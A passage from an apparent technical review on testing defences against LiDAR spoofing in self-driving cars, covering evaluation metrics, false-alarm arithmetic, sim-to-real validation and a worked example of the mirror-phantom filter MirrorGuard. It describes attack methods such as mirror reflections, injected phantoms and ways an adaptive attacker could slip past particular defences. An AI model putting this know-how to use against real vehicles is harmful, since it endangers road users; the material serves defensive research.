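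A defence can also raise AP for reasons unrelated to attacks. With CARLO, PointPillars reached an AP of 78.6, higher than on clean scans without the defence, because CARLO rejected some of the detector's ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed labelled as a car.

It is better to score the attacked object itself and to compare each attacked scan with its clean version. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari do this by measuring the share of previously detected objects that disappear and the share of boxes in the changed scan that were not there before. The comparison is needed because detectors draw many boxes that match no label even without an attack. On unmodified KITTI scans, between 42% and 68% of the six detectors' car boxes were unmatched. KITTI labels only objects in the camera's view, and the detectors reported anything with a confidence above 0.1. A tester who counted every unmatched box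 as a phantom would wrongly attribute all of these boxes to the attack.

The ranking of the same six detectors depends on the measure. On clean scans, Part-A² had the highest mAP, PV-RCNN missed the fewest cars, and PointRCNN had the smallest share of unmatched car boxes.

Testers should also state whether they average the disappearance rate over scans or over objects. Suppose one scan has a single object, which disappears, and another has nine, which all remain. The average of the two scans' rates is 50%, although only 10% of the objects disappeared.

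### False alarms over an hour of driving

A false-alarm rate that looks low in a table can be unusable on the road:

false alarms per hour = 3,600 × scans per second × objects per scan × false-alarm rate per object

A defence that checks 20 genuine objects per scan, at ten scans per second, makes 200 checks a second. A false-alarm rate of 1% per check gives two false alarms a second, or 7,200 an hour. Reducing this to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 720,000.

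Shadow-Catcher's second phase wrongly flagged 6.9% of genuine objects. In the same traffic, that rate would produce about 50,000 wrong flags an hour, before the third phase corrects any of them. Cho and colleagues gave ADoPT's rate per scan, so the calculation doesn't depend on the number of objects. At its better setting, ADoPT wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean scans, which would mean 1,620 false alarms an hour.

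Precision, the share of a defence's alarms that are correct, depends on how often attacks happen, so it doesn't show how well the defence itself works. Suppose a defence catches 95% of attacked scans and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. About 99% of its alarms are correct when half of the test scans contain an attack, but that share falls to about 1% when only one scan in 10,000 contains an attack.

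A false alarm does little harm if the vehicle only logs a warning, but it could cause a crash if the vehicle deletes a real car from the scan. Bouferroum and colleagues therefore count mistakes separately in a corridor 3.5 m wide and 25 m long ahead of the vehicle. However, their precision score for this corridor still counts correct removals from the whole scan, which pushes the score towards 100%. The number of wrong removals per hour in the corridor would be easier to interpret.

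### Agreement over several scans

A common way to reduce false alarms is to wait until the defence has flagged an object in several scans in a row. If errors in successive scans were independent, a defence with a 1% error rate would make three errors in a row with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million.

Real errors tend to persist from one scan to the next. Hau and colleagues traced their false alarms to larger objects behind the one being checked, whose points fell inside its expected shadow. A car parked in front of a van may keep being wrongly flagged for as long as the vehicle carrying the LiDAR approaches it. The table compares independent errors with errors that have a 90% chance of recurring in the next scan. In both cases the defence wrongly flags 1% of genuine objects, and an unbroken run of flags on one object counts as a single alarm.

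| Scans in a row before an alarm | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 7,100 | 720 |
| 2 | 71 | 648 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 583 |

Requiring a detector to flag an attack in three scans before raising an alarm removes almost every false alarm if errors are independent between scans, but only 19% of them if errors persist from one scan to the next. A tester should therefore run the complete three-scan rule on long attack-free drives and count the alarms, because an estimate made by multiplying the error rates can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

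Waiting for three consecutive flagged scans also delays the response. The third scan comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 3.3 m in that time. If a defence catches a phantom in 94% of scans and its misses are independent, it flags all of the first three scans only 83% of the time. An attacker who knows the rule could also switch the phantom off every third scan.

Attack success has the same ambiguity. Suppose a phantom lasts 32 scans, as in ATLAS, the ASR per scan is 0.5, and a vehicle brakes after three detections in a row. If the detector always reports half of the phantoms and never reports the others, the vehicle would brake for 50% of phantoms. If it reports every phantom in a random half of its scans, the vehicle would brake for 92%. A paper should therefore give the success rate per phantom as well as per scan.

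### What a small number of runs can prove

If a defence fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
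| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For larger n, 3/n is a good approximation. The same rule works for false alarms over time, so three hours of varied driving without a false alarm rules out a rate above about one an hour. Bouferroum and colleagues had no false removals in 4,844 simulated attack-free scans. At ten scans per second, that is about eight minutes, so the rate could still be as high as about 22 false removals an hour.

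In a closed-loop test with the mirror tilted at 45 degrees, the vehicle stopped in all 10 attacked runs without the defence and in none of the 10 with it. If the defence had no effect and the runs were independent, this split would occur by chance about once in 185,000 repeats of the test. This is very strong evidence that the defence works in this scene, but 10 runs are too few to show that it rarely fails, since a failure rate of 26% would still be consistent with the results. The runs differed only in the start-up timing of the driving software, so the 26% limit applies only to this scene.

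The performance of a trained defence can also vary between training runs. Bouferroum and colleagues trained the segmentation network SalsaNext three times to find mirror returns, changing only the random seed. The three versions found 98%, 73% and 96% of them. A paper that reported only one run could have given any of these figures.

Testers can also make a defence look better than it is by choosing its thresholds on the same scans they use to test it. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed when it tests a detector for attacks on localisation. The detector reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, but on only two validation sequences.

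### Why the drive is the unit to resample

Scans a tenth of a second apart show almost the same street, so a thousand scans from one drive contain far less information than a thousand from different drives. A rough estimate of the number of independent scans is

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of scans, m is the number per drive and ρ is the correlation between results from the same drive. The nine mirror recordings have 224 scored scans, about 25 each. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 17 independent scans. For a detection rate of 90%, the standard error would then be 7 percentage points instead of 2.

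The bootstrap is a simple way to include this in a confidence interval:

1. Draw as many drives as the test contains, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Keep all the scans from each chosen drive and recalculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

Resampling single scans rather than whole recordings would put near-copies of the same scene into every sample and make the confidence interval too narrow. For example, the nine mirror recordings contain 21,837 labelled phantom returns, of which the defence removed 96.3%. The standard error would be 0.13 percentage points if every return were an independent trial, but it is about 0.46 when calculated from the differences between recordings.

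Bouferroum and colleagues resampled blocks of neighbouring scans within each recording, which accounts for the similarity between those scans. For one recording, this gave an interval of 90.6% to 96.4%, but that interval doesn't show how much the result would change on another recording. All nine recordings come from the same site, so resampling them can't show how well the defence would work elsewhere. With so few recordings, a bootstrap interval also tends to be too narrow, and a tester should list the result for each recording next to it.

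To compare two defences, the tester should run both on the same drives and resample the difference between their scores. Some drives are hard for any defence, and taking the difference removes much of the variation this causes.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Machine-learning researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked until somebody designed an attack against the defence itself. Sun and colleagues noted in 2020 that simple attacks of this kind usually defeat defences built into a model. Similar failures have occurred in LiDAR research. Rotating the scan protected PointPillars until the attacker calculated the attack on the rotated scan, and pulse fingerprinting blocked removal attacks until Sato and colleagues developed A-HFR.

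An adaptive test should begin by stating what the attacker knows about the detector, the design of the defence, its thresholds and any random values it uses. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), which describes a LiDAR chip, specifies an attacker who may know the structure of the defence but can't predict the random parameters that the sensor chooses for each shot. Assuming that the attacker doesn't know the algorithm or its thresholds is riskier, because an attacker could buy the same vehicle and study it.

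The attack then has to fool the detector and the defence together. For CARLO, Sun and colleagues looked for phantoms that minimise

L + λV

where L is low when the detector accepts the phantom, V is the volume of the box it draws and λ sets the balance between the two. Changing the box's size changes the share of free space inside it, which CARLO measures. The attack failed, and the group's explanation was that it could only transform the whole pattern of points at once, which hardly affected the box. Their adaptive attack on SVF worked under the same restriction. It never raised the average vehicle score of the false points above 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles.

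These results rule out one way of attacking each defence. An attacker who knows CARLO could instead place the phantom at least 10 m away on a wet road, where CARLO fails.

Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need at least 200 points to make a real object look fake, assuming the attacker knows Shadow-Catcher completely and can place each point perfectly. But the calculation starts with a shadow that contains no clusters of points, as 86% of genuine shadows did. An attacker might need fewer points if the object's shadow already contained clusters.

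Testers should vary the strength of an attack within measured physical limits, such as those for the VLP-16 and newer sensors. In injection attacks, they should vary the number of points and their distance errors, and in removal attacks, the width of the attacked sector and the share of points removed. Suppose a defence rejects a detected car if more than 70% of the rays that should hit it pass through. For a car that should return 2,000 points, the share is 97% with 60 injected points and 90% with 200, so the defence catches both phantoms. With 600 points or more, it accepts every phantom. The defence would therefore look perfect in a test that stopped at 200 points and useless in one that used only 1,000. A curve of attack success against the number of points would show where the defence stops working.

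The curve also helps to check the attack software. If the success rate stays near zero even at impossibly high strengths, the attack probably has a bug or a poor search method.

Attackers can also try again. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

| Defence | Test against an attacker who knows the defence | Main limit of the test |
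|---|---|---|
| CARLO and SVF | Yes; the attacks failed | Transformed the whole point pattern at once |
| Shadow-Catcher | Yes, for making real objects look fake | No phantoms aimed at roads without returns |
| 3D-TC2 | Not for phantoms that last several scans | Each phantom appears in one scan |
| ADoPT | No | Each phantom appears in one scan |
| Rotation, filtering and similar changes | Yes; little protection remained | Attacks ignore the limits of a laser |
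| PointGuard and PointCert | A proof covers every attack up to a set size | Isolated objects instead of road scans |
| PULSAR-Net | No | The group considered such an attack impractical |
| MirrorGuard | Yes, including brighter phantoms | Brightness changed in software |

### Checklist for reading a published result

- Which sensor and which kind of test data did the group use, and could a real attacker have produced the altered scans?
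- Did they measure returns, flagged objects, detections or vehicle behaviour, and does the conclusion stay at that level?
- What counts as a successful attack? Look for the box-matching rule, the confidence threshold and any attempts left out of the total.
- How often does the same "success" occur in the clean version of the scan?
- Is there a score for the attacked object itself, or only AP for the whole dataset?
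- Is the false-alarm rate per return, object, scan or hour, and how many hours of attack-free driving support it?
- If the defence waits for several scans, did the group test that rule on continuous drives and report the delay?
- Did they choose the thresholds on different drives from the ones they scored, with one setting for all attacks?
- How many separate drives, places and training runs are there, and does the confidence interval treat drives as the unit?
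- What did the attacker know, and did the attack target the defence as well as the detector?
- At what attack strength does the defence fail, and is that within reach of measured equipment?
- Did they test both injection and removal?

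## Checking simulated results against real sensors

A simulator that leaves out something that causes trouble on a real road gives the tester false confidence. It can also add errors of its own, and the tester may then spend weeks on failures that would never happen outside the simulation. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes.

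### Four kinds of agreement

For someone testing a LiDAR defence, the claim that a simulation matches reality can mean four different things.

| Question | How to measure it | What a yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do the points match? | Distances between simulated and real points | Whether the remaining differences matter to the detector |
| Does the detector give the same output? | Boxes from the simulated scan compared with boxes from the real one | Whether the outputs still agree during an attack |
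| Does the attack succeed equally often? | Attack success rate (ASR) on both | Whether the defence works equally well, since it may use data that the detector ignores |
| Do defences keep the same order of merit? | Ranking of several defences on both | Whether even the best one is good enough on a real sensor |

How closely simulated results must match real ones depends on the purpose of the test. A simulation that exaggerates the scores of two defences can still be used to choose between them if it ranks them correctly, but deciding whether a vehicle is safe requires accurate scores.

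An attack can have the same success rate in real and simulated scenes without succeeding in the same ones. If it works in 20 of 40 real scenes and in 20 of their 40 simulated copies, the attack success rate (ASR) is 0.50 in both cases, but the 20 simulated scenes may not be copies of the 20 real ones where it worked. A tester should therefore compare the results scene by scene.

### Chamfer distance

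The Chamfer distance is a common measure of how well two point clouds match. For clouds P and Q, it is

CD = (1/|P|) Σ_p min_q ‖p − q‖² + (1/|Q|) Σ_q min_p ‖q − p‖²

Here |P| is the number of points in P. The first term is the average squared distance from each point p in P to its nearest point in Q. The second is the same average from Q to P.

Suppose a real scan has three points on a wall, at (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, 2) in metres. The simulated scan has the first two in the right places, but its third point is at (13, 2) because the simulated wall has a gap. From real to simulated, the squared distances to the nearest point are 0, 0 and 1, because the simulated point nearest to (10, 2) is (10, 1). From simulated to real, they are 0, 0 and 9. The Chamfer distance is the sum of the two averages, 1/3 + 9/3 = 3.33 square metres. From real to simulated, the missing wall point counts as an error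 of only 1 m, although the simulated range is almost 3 m too long.

Averaging over a full scan can hide the returns that a defence depends on. Suppose an attacker adds a phantom of 60 points, enough to fool Apollo, to a scan of 100,000. If each added point is 2 m from the nearest genuine one, the Chamfer distance is 60 × 4 / 100,060 = 0.0024. A small range error that moves every point by 5 cm can give a larger distance, up to 0.005.

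When the robustness-testing framework *LiDAR-SHIELD* moved KITTI points by up to 5 cm, the Chamfer distance was 0.0040 and the detector SECOND kept 91% of its mean average precision (mAP). When it added 300 points, the distance was only 0.0008, but SECOND kept 72% of its mAP.

It is more useful to compare the scans ray by ray, with a separate comparison for the region that the defence examines. For CARLO, that means the rays that pass through or near a detected box. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) offers another quick check: comparing the number of points on real and simulated objects at each distance. This can reveal a badly configured sensor, but it is not meant to predict how well driving software will perform.

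### Rebuilding recorded scenes

If a tester compares a Boston street with a CARLA town, any difference could come from the streets or from the sensor model. The paired-scene method removes most of this ambiguity:

1. Record a real drive and label the position of every vehicle over time.
2. Build 3D models of the street and vehicles, place them in the recorded positions and simulate the same sensor.
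3. Run the same software on the real and simulated scans and compare its outputs.

In *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023) checked simulated results against real sensor data for twenty 20-second recordings of a Californian highway. Their vehicle had three LiDARs with 128 lasers each, and its software detected vehicles, predicted their movements and planned a path.

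Detection agreement is the average precision (AP) of the detector's boxes on the simulated scan, with its boxes on the real scan treated as ground truth. A score of 1 means that the detector drew the same boxes on both scans, including any wrong ones. Comparing ordinary AP between the scans can miss disagreements. If a detector misses one car in the real scan and a different car in the simulated scan, its recall is the same on both, but the outputs disagree about two cars.

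The group then copied parts of the real scan into the simulated one to see which errors mattered. In the table, planning discrepancy is the distance between the two planned paths five seconds ahead, so lower is better.

| Correction to the simulated scan | Difference in ordinary AP | Detection agreement | Planning discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Remove returns that the real sensor lost | 0.035 | 0.75 | 3.30 |
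| Add extra echoes | 0.044 | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Add points on rays that returned nothing in simulation | 0.046 | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| Add extra echoes and missing points | 0.056 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| Correct the distances | 0.052 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Correct the distances and remove lost returns | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Correcting the distances helped more than any other single change. The distance errors came from sensor noise, inaccurate 3D shapes and materials such as glass, where a real pulse may pass through a window that stops the simulated one. The extra echoes made up about 5% of the points but clearly improved the planned path. Adding both the extra echoes and missing points made the detector's outputs more alike, even though the difference in ordinary AP grew.

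Detection agreement fell the most, from 0.77 to 0.49, when the simulation left out the movement of other vehicles during a scan, as CARLA's one-step scans do. Vehicle shapes also mattered, and agreement was 0.68 with only artist-made models.

The group's *Supplementary Material for Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023) shows that simulated points can closely match real ones without leading to the same decisions. When the group corrected which rays produced a return, the simulated and real scans agreed perfectly on which rays returned for all three sensors, and the median distance error was between 9 and 21 cm. But detection agreement was only 0.81, and the planning discrepancy was 3.22, the same as with no correction.

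Agreement also fell sharply with distance. Without corrections, it was 0.95 for vehicles within 40 m, 0.60 between 80 and 150 m, and 0.35 beyond 150 m. A test with a phantom 10 m ahead is therefore more likely to match reality than one in which a removal attack begins at 110 m.

These figures come from ordinary highway driving without attacks, and the software did not use brightness. The group had trained the detector on both real and simulated data, which may have made its outputs on the two agree more closely than those of a detector trained only on real scans.

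### Separating the simulator from the training data

A detector can do badly in simulation because the simulated scans are poor or because it was trained on different data. Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, separated these causes by training and testing detectors on matching real and simulated scans. They recreated drives of autonomous racing cars in Las Vegas in simulation and used 6,000 real and 6,000 simulated scans. The table shows the average precision (AP) of the PointRCNN detector, averaged over five training runs.

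| Training scans | Real test scans | Simulated test scans | Simulated test scans with 2 cm noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0 | 62.5 | 52.3 |
| Simulated | 38.2 | 96.8 | 88.5 |
| Simulated with 2 cm noise | 41.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |

The detector trained on real scans did better in simulation than on the real sensor. The simulated cars had more points (an average of 251, compared with 219) and cleaner outlines. In a removal test, this could make the attack look weaker than it is, because the simulated cars are easier to detect.

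Adding 2 cm of noise lowered the AP from 62.5 to 52.3, almost exactly the real value, but it also lowered recall from 87% to 77%, below the real value of 81%. The simulation with noise therefore had a different balance of mistakes from the real data, despite the similar AP. The real AP was also too low in places, because the group's automatic labels were sometimes misplaced, in one case by about 0.8 m.

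Deleting a random 20% of the simulated points reduced the Chamfer distance to the real scans by about 2%, but training on the thinned scans made the detector slightly worse on real data. Huch and colleagues attribute the smaller distance to outliers. They may also have summed the distances instead of averaging them, in which case having fewer points would by itself lower the total. Their reported values are above two million, far too large for an average in square metres.

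Labels can also create differences that have nothing to do with the LiDAR. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) examines detectors trained on digital twins (simulated copies of real places) and tested on a roadside LiDAR. The twins had no walking pedestrians, far more points per scan, smaller objects with tighter boxes, and, at one site, an offset between the simulated and real coordinates. If a simulator's box around a car measures 4.2 by 1.8 by 1.5 m and a human labeller's measures 4.5 by 2.0 by 1.6 m, their intersection over union is only 0.79 even when the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one. A small position error would push it below the usual threshold of 0.7.

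### LiDAR-SHIELD on KITTI and CARLA

*LiDAR-SHIELD* runs the same attack software against two detectors, SECOND and PointPillars, on real scans from KITTI and 3,000 simulated scans from CARLA's Town06 map. Both sets of scans use 64 lasers. The table shows how much of its clean mAP each detector kept under attack.

| Attack | SECOND, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, KITTI | PointPillars, CARLA |
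|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move points up to 5 cm | 90.9% | 89.1% | 33.0% | 22.8% |
| Move points up to 7 cm | 83.1% | 82.8% | 19.6% | 13.9% |
| Move points up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 73.2% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| Delete 0.5% of points | 83.2% | 95.3% | 80.3% | 90.0% |
| Delete 1.0% of points | 74.2% | 91.8% | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Delete 1.5% of points | 68.0% | 85.3% | 57.4% | 80.0% |
| Add 300 points, shifted up to 30 cm | 71.7% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 95.9% |
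| Add 300 points, shifted up to 50 cm | 65.3% | 78.5% | 75.8% | 93.9% |
| Add 300 points, shifted up to 70 cm | 71.1% | 77.2% | 76.8% | 89.7% |

The two detectors ranked in the same order in CARLA as on KITTI in all nine settings. SECOND was more robust to moved and deleted points, and PointPillars was more robust to added points. But every attack that deleted or added points did less damage in CARLA than on KITTI. Deleting 1.5% of the points reduced SECOND's mAP by 32% on KITTI but only 15% in CARLA.

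For moved points, the results for SECOND were nearly identical at 5 and 7 cm. This helps explain why a 7 cm attack slightly improved SECOND in Zhang, Hou and Yuan's KITTI tests but weakened it in the CARLA tests by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues. *LiDAR-SHIELD* found that the attack weakened SECOND on KITTI too, so the disagreement probably came from differences in the attack software or the trained detectors, not the simulator. Its CARLA results for moved points match those of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, but the two research teams overlap, so this agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

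The differences for deleted and added points have at least three possible causes.

- **The simulator.** Cleaner outlines could help a detector to recognise a car that has lost some of its points.
- **The scenes.** Nearby cars have more points and are harder to hide, so the result depends on how far away the cars are. The Chamfer distances suggest that the scans differed in this kind of way. When the attack on SECOND deleted 1.5% of the points, the deleted points were typically about 1 m from the nearest surviving point on KITTI and 3.7 m in CARLA.
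- **The training data.** The paper gives neither the data used to train the detectors for CARLA nor their clean mAP there. The second omission makes the percentages hard to interpret. On KITTI, SECOND's clean mAP was 70.4, so losing 32% meant losing 22.6 points. If its clean mAP in CARLA were 95, losing the same 22.6 points would still leave it with 76%.

To find out why simulated and real results differ, a tester could rebuild some KITTI scenes in CARLA and attack the same trained detector on both versions. Any remaining difference would come from the simulated sensor or 3D models. Moving the cars in the simulated version would show the effect of the scenes, and retraining the detector on simulated scans would show the effect of the training data.

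### From CARLA to a printed object

*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for testing objects that hide a car when placed on its roof. The framework starts with a sphere and adjusts the surface so that the detector draws worse boxes or gives them lower confidence. A smoothness rule discourages shapes that would be hard to make. The software then calculates where the LiDAR's rays would hit the object and adds those points to the scan.

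The group designed the objects using KITTI and tested them on KITTI and in CARLA. They define success as the relative fall in AP, so a fall from 80 to 60 counts as 25%. This is different from the share of cars that the object hides. The table compares a plain sphere with one of their optimised shapes.

| Detector | Plain sphere, KITTI | Optimised shape, KITTI | Plain sphere, CARLA | Optimised shape, CARLA |
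|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 15.3% | 37.3% | 48.3% | 61.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 21.5% | 30.7% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 11.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| SECOND | 9.6% | 17.2% | 47.0% | 46.0% |

The optimised shape did more damage than the plain sphere to every detector in the table on KITTI, but only to PointRCNN in CARLA. Almost any object on the roof might have had a similar effect in CARLA, so the high scores there don't show that the optimised shapes transferred well. The labels also differed, because the CARLA data had no boxes. The group instead used the detector's own boxes from the clean scans as ground truth where those boxes matched the simulated cars.

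The noise setting had a large effect in separate CARLA driving scenarios. In one, where a car suddenly merged into the vehicle's lane, the plain sphere reduced the mAP of PointPillars from 0.61 to 0.58 (5%) without noise, and from 0.73 to 0.41 (44%) with noise of standard deviation 0.2. If that setting is in metres, it is ten times the spread that Rife and Li measured on a real wall. Oddly, with no object on the roof, the detector scored higher with noise than without it.

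Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed an object, put it on a small car and scanned it with a real LiDAR. They report that the attack worked, so at least one simulated shape kept its effect on a physical sensor. They did not measure a success rate, and they left real tests out of their formal procedure because of the cost and the lack of a standard set-up. They conclude that simulation can be an effective substitute for physical tests, but a single small demonstration is too little evidence for that conclusion.

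It is also unknown whether the optimised shape works better than a plain sphere in reality, and the KITTI and CARLA results disagree on this. A useful follow-up would scan the same car at the same distances with each object on its roof and with nothing there. It should also use the brightness that the sensor measures, which the group set to zero for every point.

### Whether defences keep their order

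None of these four comparisons tested several defences against matching real and simulated attacks, so they provide no direct evidence that defences would rank the same in simulation and reality. The two detectors in *LiDAR-SHIELD* kept the same order, but the roof objects ranked differently in KITTI and CARLA. A ranking of defences could also change if one of them relies on something that is simulated inaccurately.

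Suppose defence A checks for unusual brightness and defence B checks for missing ground returns. With CARLA's simple brightness model, A could catch every phantom. On a real sensor, genuine points vary much more in brightness, so B might perform better.

Agreement between simulated and real rankings is also weak evidence when only two or three defences are compared. If the real order were random, it would match the simulated one half of the time for two defences, one time in six for three, and one time in 24 (about 4%) for four. The scores need to be far enough apart that the order wouldn't change if the tester repeated the experiment on other drives.

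### Deciding which real tests are still needed

Real attacks are expensive, so it makes sense to use them only where the simulation can't settle the question.

1. **Write the claim as a number with conditions.** For example: "On this sensor, the defence flags at least 90% of phantoms between 5 and 20 m away, with at most one false alarm an hour." The real tests then need to cover that sensor and those distances, but not a phantom at 80 m.
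2. **List everything in the scan that the defence uses.** This could include distances, brightness, gaps, extra echoes, earlier scans or the detector's boxes.
3. **Find out where each simulated value came from.** A value measured on the target sensor needs less checking than one taken from another sensor or left at the simulator's default.
4. **Vary the doubtful values in simulation.** If the defence passes across the whole plausible range, a real measurement of that value can wait. If a modest change turns a pass into a fail, the tester has to measure it. The noise setting in the roof-object scenarios would fall into this second group.
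5. **Run the defence on real drives without attacks.** This step is always necessary for a claim about false alarms.
6. **Carry out real attacks near the predicted limit.** If the simulation predicts that the defence fails above 600 injected points, the tester should try 400, 600 and 800. An attack with 20 points would probably fail in both worlds, even if the simulator were poor.
7. **Rebuild those real attacks in simulation and compare them one by one.** If they disagree, the tester should correct the simulator and check it on new attacks, since it will naturally fit the ones used to correct it.

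Step 2 largely determines which recordings are worth making.

| What the defence uses | What the simulator may get wrong | Smallest useful real test |
|---|---|---|
| Rays that pass through an object | Glass, extra echoes and misplaced boxes | Parked cars of several types and colours |
| Gaps in the ground returns | Wet roads and dark surfaces | The same roads when dry and wet |
| Brightness | Paint, viewing angle and the sensor's own scale | Ordinary surfaces and the attack signal at several distances |
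| Earlier scans | Movement during a scan and errors in the vehicle's position | Drives in traffic at the claimed speed |
| The full waveform | Pulse shape, noise and saturation | Real attack pulses at several strengths |

The last row applies to defences such as PULSAR-Net, which Yoshida and colleagues did test against a real laser. *DENALI* (2026), a dataset recorded with low-cost LiDARs, illustrates why such tests matter. Its developers built digital copies of their recording set-up, which produced waveforms that looked similar to the real ones but had the wrong pulse width, noise, timing variation and brightness scale.

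When an outcome is too dangerous to test at full speed, a tester can repeat a real low-speed drive in simulation and check that the vehicle detects the obstacle and starts to brake at the same places as in the real drive. Agreement at 5 km/h may not hold at 60 km/h, because the scan distortion and braking distance are much larger. A real vehicle can safely record scans at 60 km/h on a clear test track with the laser running and a human driver in control, so the tester can at least check the sensor data at that speed.

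The number of real attempts needed depends on how precise the claim is. A tester needs about 96 independent attempts to measure a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Thirty attempts give a margin of about 18 points. That may be enough to show that a defence with a simulated detection rate of 95% detects only half of the real phantoms, but not to confirm that the simulated rate is right to within a few points.

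## A full evaluation worked through: MirrorGuard

MirrorGuard is a software filter that removes the phantoms created by roadside mirrors. Bouferroum and colleagues ran it with almost the same settings in simulation and on recordings of a real attack, so readers can check which simulated results held on a real sensor.

### The attacker

The attacker places one flat, stationary mirror beside the road before the vehicle arrives. The mirror reflects either the approaching vehicle or a parked car the attacker has chosen, and a phantom copy of that object appears behind the mirror. The attacker controls the mirror's size, angle and surface and may know every setting of the defence, but can't touch the vehicle or its software.

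The group leaves out mirrors that hide real objects, curved or moving mirrors, and bad weather. Two of these cases have been demonstrated. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used a mirror to hide a traffic cone from a LiDAR at all four angles they tried. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDrift*, used a motor to turn a mirror back and forth, which shifted the position calculated from the scans by up to 6.03 m even though the LiDAR used pulse fingerprinting. MirrorGuard's results don't show that it protects against either attack.

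### Three tests for a reflected return

A flat mirror makes a point q appear at

q′ = q − 2((q − m) · n) n

where m is the centre of the mirror and n is a vector of length 1 that points straight out of its surface.

In this example, a mirror stands 8 m ahead of the sensor and 3 m to the right, so m = (8, 3). It is angled at 45 degrees, with unit normal n = (−0.707, −0.707). The corner of a parked car is 5 m ahead and 5 m to the left, at q = (5, −5). Then q − m = (−3, −8), and its dot product with n is 7.78. Subtracting 2 × 7.78 × n, or (−11, −11), from q gives q′ = (16, 6). The LiDAR therefore reports a point 16 m ahead and 6 m to the right, at a distance of 17.1 m. This equals the distance the light travelled each way, 8.54 m between the sensor and the mirror and another 8.54 m between the mirror and the car.

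The defence has only the reported point p and has to work backwards. **The first test is whether the ray to p crosses the mirror.** The ray meets the mirror's plane at λp, where

λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

For p = (16, 6), λ is 0.5 and the ray crosses at (8, 3), the centre of the mirror. For a genuine point on a wall at (16, 7), λ is 0.478 and the ray crosses at (7.65, 3.35), 49 cm from the centre. If the mirror is 90 cm wide, the ray passes 4 cm outside its edge, so the defence should keep the point. Neighbouring rays from the sensor in the recordings are about 5 cm apart at this distance, so the defence has to locate the edge to within about one ray spacing.

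**The second test uses the fact that a mirror is opaque.** If λ is between 0 and 1, the mirror is nearer than the reported point. Light can't reach that point through the mirror, so the return must be a reflection. The first two tests would be enough if the mirror were perfectly measured, but the software has to estimate which surfaces are mirrors and where they end.

**The third test is brightness.** The light hits the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so

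I_phantom ≈ ρ² · ε · I_object

where ρ is the share of light the mirror reflects, and ε covers smaller effects such as viewing angle and sensor calibration. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light leaves 81% after two reflections. The real phantoms were much darker, at 0.14 to 0.17 times the brightness of other surfaces at the same range. To cause this alone, the mirror would have to reflect only about 40% of the light. But Yahia and colleagues describe their mirrors as highly reflective glass with a silver backing. Some of the darkness probably came from the reflected car, or from laser beams that only partly hit the mirror. An attacker may therefore be able to make a much brighter phantom by reflecting something else.

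### From three tests to a filter

MirrorGuard applies the tests in four steps:

1. Ignore the road surface, group the other returns into clusters and look for flat, upright surfaces 2 to 18 m away with at least 80 returns. Treat a surface as a suspected mirror if it is at least three times as bright as its surroundings.
2. Find clusters behind a suspected mirror that have at least half of their returns inside its outline.
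3. Check the height, opacity and brightness of each cluster and follow it from scan to scan. The main rules need at least four scans to confirm a phantom, and brighter clusters need more. Two extra rules cover small or sparse phantoms.
4. Delete the confirmed phantom and neighbouring dark returns. Keep following it for a short time if it fails a check in a later scan.

The filter holds back returns near suspected mirrors while it waits for confirmation. In the real recordings, these returns made up 4.9% of a scan on average. In the closed-loop tests, they reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. The filter could therefore also delay detection of a real pedestrian who steps out beside a suspected mirror, and a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h covers 4.1 m in 0.73 seconds.

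The 80-return minimum is a possible weakness. On a sensor that records one return per ray, a ray that produces a phantom point can't also produce a return from the mirror's surface, so the returns that reveal the mirror must come from its surroundings or from other rays that its surface scatters back. Yahia and colleagues mounted their mirror tiles on a white board, which probably made the mirror easier to find. When Bouferroum and colleagues deleted 75% of the board's returns from the recordings, MirrorGuard still removed 89% of the phantom. A clean mirror with no board around it would be a harder test.

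### Adding a mirror to CARLA

The group simulated the reflections with a virtual LiDAR placed at the mirror image of the real one's position. Nagata and colleagues had used the same idea to add reflections to recorded scans. When they checked this with a VLP-32c, the Chamfer distance between the simulated and measured points was 0.028 m.

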